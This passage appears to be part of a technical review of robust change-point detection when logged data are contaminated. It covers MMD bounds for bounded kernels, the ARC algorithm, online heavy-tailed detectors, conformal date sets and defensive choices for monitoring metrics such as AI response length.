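Suppose a system's answers average 400 tokens and a logging fault starts recording 5% of them as empty. The recorded average falls to 380, although the system has not changed. If an update raises the true average to 421 tokens at the same time, the recorded average stays at 400, and a chart of the mean misses a real change. A kernel detector would respond to the cluster of zeros, but its alarm would not distinguish the fault from the update.

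Heavy tails are a different problem. Their extreme values belong to normal behaviour and follow the same distribution at all times, so they make averages noisier, but with finite variance longer windows reduce the noise. Isolated outliers are few and scattered, and most methods for them assume that their distribution never changes. Huber contamination can begin, end or shift at any time, which leaves a bias that no amount of data averages away. Its values need not be extreme, since a duplicate entry looks perfectly ordinary. (When the mix of requests changes, by contrast, every entry is genuine.)

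The model assumes that observations are corrupted at random, whereas outages corrupt whole blocks. Li and Yu point out that a corrupted block next to a change can shift the change's estimated date by the length of the block.

### What a bounded kernel guarantees

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the true distributions before and after a change, and let $R$ and $S$ be the contaminating ones. The contamination hides the change completely if

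$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R = (1-\varepsilon)Q + \varepsilon S.$$

Mean embeddings are averages, so they satisfy the same equation, which rearranges to

$$\mu_P - \mu_Q = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,(\mu_S - \mu_R).$$

For a kernel with values between 0 and 1,

$$\|\mu_S-\mu_R\|^2 = \|\mu_S\|^2 + \|\mu_R\|^2 - 2\langle\mu_S,\mu_R\rangle \le 1 + 1 - 0 = 2.$$

Contamination can therefore make $P$ and $Q$ look identical only if

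$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) \le \frac{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

which is about 0.074 at 5% contamination. The doubled standard deviation from the earlier example has a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of about 0.31, four times this limit. A rise in the mean of a normal score exceeds the limit once it is larger than about 0.17 standard deviations. An unbounded kernel, such as the linear one, gives no such protection, because a small share of extreme values can move the MMD by any amount.

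Contamination can also create a difference where none exists, so this bound does not supply a threshold. If $P=Q$, the observed MMD can still reach $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, or 0.071 at 5% contamination. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives a version for any bounded kernel, in which contamination moves a distribution by an MMD of at most $2\kappa\varepsilon$, where $\kappa^2$ is the largest value of $k(x,x)$. If the operator knew both observed distributions exactly, a threshold just above 0.071 would rule out alarms from contamination alone. But only changes with an MMD above 0.149 would be certain to cross it, and smaller ones could be missed even though the contaminated distributions differ.

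In practice the operator has only samples, which add random error. If 5% of observations are corrupt on average, a window of 50 has about a 10% chance of containing five or more corrupt observations, at least double the average share. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (2019), which studies fitting models by minimising the MMD, finds that contamination starts to dominate the sampling error when the contamination rate $\varepsilon$ exceeds roughly $1/\sqrt n$. At a rate of 5%, contamination starts to dominate at about 400 observations, and longer windows bring little improvement.

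The bound does not give a detection delay either. When the standard deviation doubles, 5% contamination could lower the observed squared MMD from 0.094 to 0.049. By the delay formula for the online kernel CUSUM, this would roughly double the delay. Raising the threshold to allow for contamination would lengthen it further.

### The detection boundary for a mean

Li and Yu work out how large a change in the mean must be for any method to find it in a contaminated record. Let $\kappa$ now stand for the size of the smallest jump, $\sigma$ for an upper limit on the standard deviation, $n$ for the length of the record and $L$ for its shortest segment. The boundary is of order

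$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma} \approx \sqrt{\max\left\{\varepsilon,\ \frac{\log n}{L}\right\}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ observations and segments of at least $L = 1{,}000$, $(\log n)/L$ is about 0.009, so contamination well below 1% makes detection no harder, to first order. At 5%, the contamination term dominates, and lengthening the segments no longer helps.

Their proof also shows that no method can reliably locate every jump smaller than $2\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is 0.45 standard deviations at 5% contamination. This is a worst case over all distributions with limited variance, including those whose mean depends on rare, very large values that contamination can imitate. For a normally distributed score, 5% contamination can completely hide a shift of at most 0.13 standard deviations.

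The ARC algorithm compares robust means in neighbouring windows of $h$ observations. To compute a robust mean, it finds the shortest interval that contains most of the values in one half of the window, then averages the values from the other half that fall inside that interval. If the window and threshold are suitable and the jumps are large enough, ARC will, with high probability, find the right number of changes and locate each to within $2h$ observations. The recommended $h$ is 10 to 30 times $\log n$, or 92 to 276 for a record of 10,000 observations. ARC requires $\varepsilon$ as an input, although a version that estimates it performed comparably in simulations.

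In one test, Li and Yu altered 150 of roughly 1,400 daily pollution readings from Beijing to suggest a false change. Two other robust methods then reported the false change and missed the two changes they had found in the original data. The automatic version of ARC still found those two and did not report the false one. However, when ARC's competitors detected changes correctly, they usually dated them more accurately than ARC did. ARC also splits the data at random, so its results vary between runs. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022) argues that splitting the data can hide or remove true changes, and reports better detection with an algorithm that does not split the data.

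### Online detection with heavy tails

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this theory to streams. The method limits the probability $\alpha$ of ever raising a false alarm, and the paper shows how the detection delay depends on the size of the jump. In the table, $\Delta$ is the number of observations before the change, $\theta$ describes how fast the tails fade (2 for normal noise, 1 for Laplace noise), and $v$ is the number of finite moments when the tails are heavier.

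| Size of the jump $\kappa$ | Order of delay, exponential tails | Order of delay, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| Too small for the contamination level or the history | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Moderate | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)/\kappa^2$ | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)/\kappa^2$ |
| Large | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)/\kappa^\theta$ | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)/(v\log\kappa)$ |
| Very large | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

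In the last row, a larger jump no longer shortens the delay. A single extreme value may be corrupt, and $k$ corrupt values in a row have probability up to $\varepsilon^k$, so the detector has to wait until corruption becomes an implausible explanation. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, $\alpha=1\%$ and a week of one-minute observations before the change, the formula gives a delay of about five observations, if we ignore constants.

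Their detector compares the first $s$ observations with the latest $s$, for many values of $s$. It uses medians for short windows and robust means like ARC's for long ones. The false-alarm guarantee requires a known $\varepsilon$ below 9%. This guarantee also makes the detector slow to find moderate shifts. At observation 10,080 with $\alpha=5\%$, the theorem allows robust means only for windows of at least 594 observations.

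Tang and colleagues simulated streams of 2,400 observations with 10% contamination, a change after the first 600 and a permitted false-alarm probability of 20%. With Laplace noise, shifts of up to 0.03 standard deviations produced no more alarms than an unchanged stream. For larger shifts, detection delays fell as the shift grew and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. But the contaminating values had mean zero throughout, so the test was much milder than the theorem's worst case.

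For vectors, the smallest detectable jump in Tang and colleagues' theory includes a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{p\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, where $p$ is the number of coordinates. At 5% contamination, this is about 0.09 for one coordinate and 2.4 for 768, in units of one coordinate's standard deviation. They say their multivariate rates may not be sharp, and their theory assumes independent coordinates, which text embeddings do not have.

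### Angular kernels

Ray Choudhury and Xie's measure, which averages comparisons of single coordinates, also limits the influence of extreme values, but does so by using only the order of observations. For each coordinate, it checks whether a third observation lies between two others. A value of a million therefore has the same effect as any other value larger than the rest, and the measure needs no finite mean or variance.

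If nothing else has changed, 5% contamination can separate two distribution functions by at most 0.05. It can therefore raise the measure by at most $2\times0.05^2=0.005$, out of a maximum of 2/3. However, when the measure is averaged over $d$ weakly dependent coordinates, the random noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, so even a small bias can cause an alarm if it affects thousands of coordinates.

The online version scans windows of fixed length and uses one clean reference block of the same length to estimate the noise. In simulations with windows of ten observations, the average run length (ARL) was between 486 and 543, close to the target of 500. With Cauchy noise, which has no finite mean, the detector found a shift in location after an average of 43 observations with 200 coordinates and 2 with 1,000. It needed 63 observations to detect a doubling of scale with 5,000 coordinates and 394 with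 200, which is little better than waiting for a false alarm. The streams had heavy tails but no separate corrupted fraction, so the results are good evidence that the detector resists extreme values but only indirect evidence about Huber contamination.

### Confidence sets for the date

*Conformal Changepoint Localization and Root Cause Analysis with Corrupted Observations* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how corruption affects Hore and Ramdas's conformal confidence sets. If every observation has the same chance of corruption and the corrupted values all come from one distribution, the observations on each side of the change remain exchangeable. The sets therefore keep their coverage at any level of corruption, but they can become too large to be useful.

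To shrink the confidence sets, Yu and colleagues give less weight to observations that are hard for a classifier to place before or after the change. Shuffling observations within a segment does not affect how the method sets the weights, so the coverage guarantee still holds. The table shows the average number of dates in a 95% confidence set. The learned weights come from a model trained to make the sets small, and the last column uses perfect knowledge of which observations are corrupt.

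| Record and length | Clean, no weights | 70% corrupt, no weights | 70% corrupt, simple cutoff | 70% corrupt, learned weights | 70% corrupt, corruption known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, then sketches (800) | 2.1 | 137.4 | 18.8 | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| Images of worms, then snails (400) | 1.0 | 345.3 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Daily phone activity in Milan (63) | 4.2 | 56.4 | 36.5 | 30.1 | 26.6 |

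The cutoff and the learned weights in the table both use the true contamination level. Weights learned without that level gave sets of 6.8, 5.6 and 36.9 dates, and on the clean Milan data they enlarged the set from 4.2 to 8.1 dates. The same approach can identify which of several streams changed first. With five streams and 70% corruption, a simple cutoff reduced the average set from 4.8 candidate streams to 1.8.

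This method is hard to use for an unforeseen change because the classifier needs clean, labelled examples from before and after the change. The coverage guarantee can also fail if a logging fault begins partway through a segment, because the observations in that segment are then no longer exchangeable.

### Corruption in autocorrelated streams

None of these four sets of guarantees allows autocorrelation. Li and Yu assume independent observations, as do Tang and colleagues. Ray Choudhury and Xie allow dependence between coordinates but not over time, and Yu and colleagues require exchangeability within each segment. If corruption affects each entry independently, thinning an $m$-dependent stream still produces independent observations, with the usual loss of data.

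Khamesi and colleagues tested CHASM on corrupted autoregressive streams, in which up to 40% of the noise terms had three times the normal standard deviation. The noise has mean zero and a distribution that doesn't change over time, so it resembles heavy tails more than a fault that starts on a particular day.

Boniece and colleagues' monitor allows autocorrelation, and using a bounded kernel limits the influence of each entry. But its null hypothesis is about the distribution of the recorded data, so corruption that begins during monitoring counts as a change. A tolerance on the MMD could allow for this, but the theory would have to be extended to cover it.

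Corruption can also make autocorrelation look weaker than it is. Suppose a fault replaces 5% of a standard normal autoregression with coefficient 0.8 by independent values with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The correlation between neighbouring observations drops from 0.8 to 0.12, and the variance inflation factor drops from 9 to 2.2. An operator who combined the lower factor with a robust estimate of the spread would set the threshold too low. It is safer to estimate the autocorrelation from the same clipped scores or kernel features that the detector uses.

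### Defensive choices

The delay law implies that small enough changes can go undetected for a long time even in a clean stream, but an operator can limit the additional damage from corruption.

The reference sample needs the most protection. The operator should check it against an independent record, store it where the monitored system cannot change it, and require a review before replacing it. If 5% of a standard normal reference sample consists of false values ten standard deviations above the mean, an upper limit set three estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean rises from 3 to 7.7. With the median and the median absolute deviation, the latter of which Li and Yu also use to estimate spread, the limit rises only to about 3.3.

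Trimming or clipping limits the effect of extreme values in new data. With 5% contamination, the mean of a standard normal score can move by any amount. Clipping the scores at three standard deviations limits that shift to at most 0.15. The median can move by at most 0.07, even without clipping. These methods can also hide a real change, such as a few agent runs that start to loop and produce very large outputs. The operator should therefore monitor the share of trimmed or clipped observations as a separate stream.

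Bounded kernels extend this protection to whole distributions without deleting any observations. The operator still has to choose a plausible contamination level. Setting it too low can cause false alarms, while setting it too high makes the detector miss moderate changes.

Measuring the same quantity in several independent ways helps separate a fault in the log from a change in the system. Response length, for example, can be measured from the application's own count, the provider's billing record and a direct count on a sample of stored answers. If each source independently has a 2% chance of failing in a given week, at least one fails about every 17 weeks, but at least two fail in the same week only about once in 16 years. Requiring two sources to agree before declaring a change in the system therefore prevents most false alarms caused by faulty logs. It also delays real alarms and can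 miss a change that only one source records, so an alarm from a single source should still prompt a check. The benefit disappears if all three sources depend on the same logging service.
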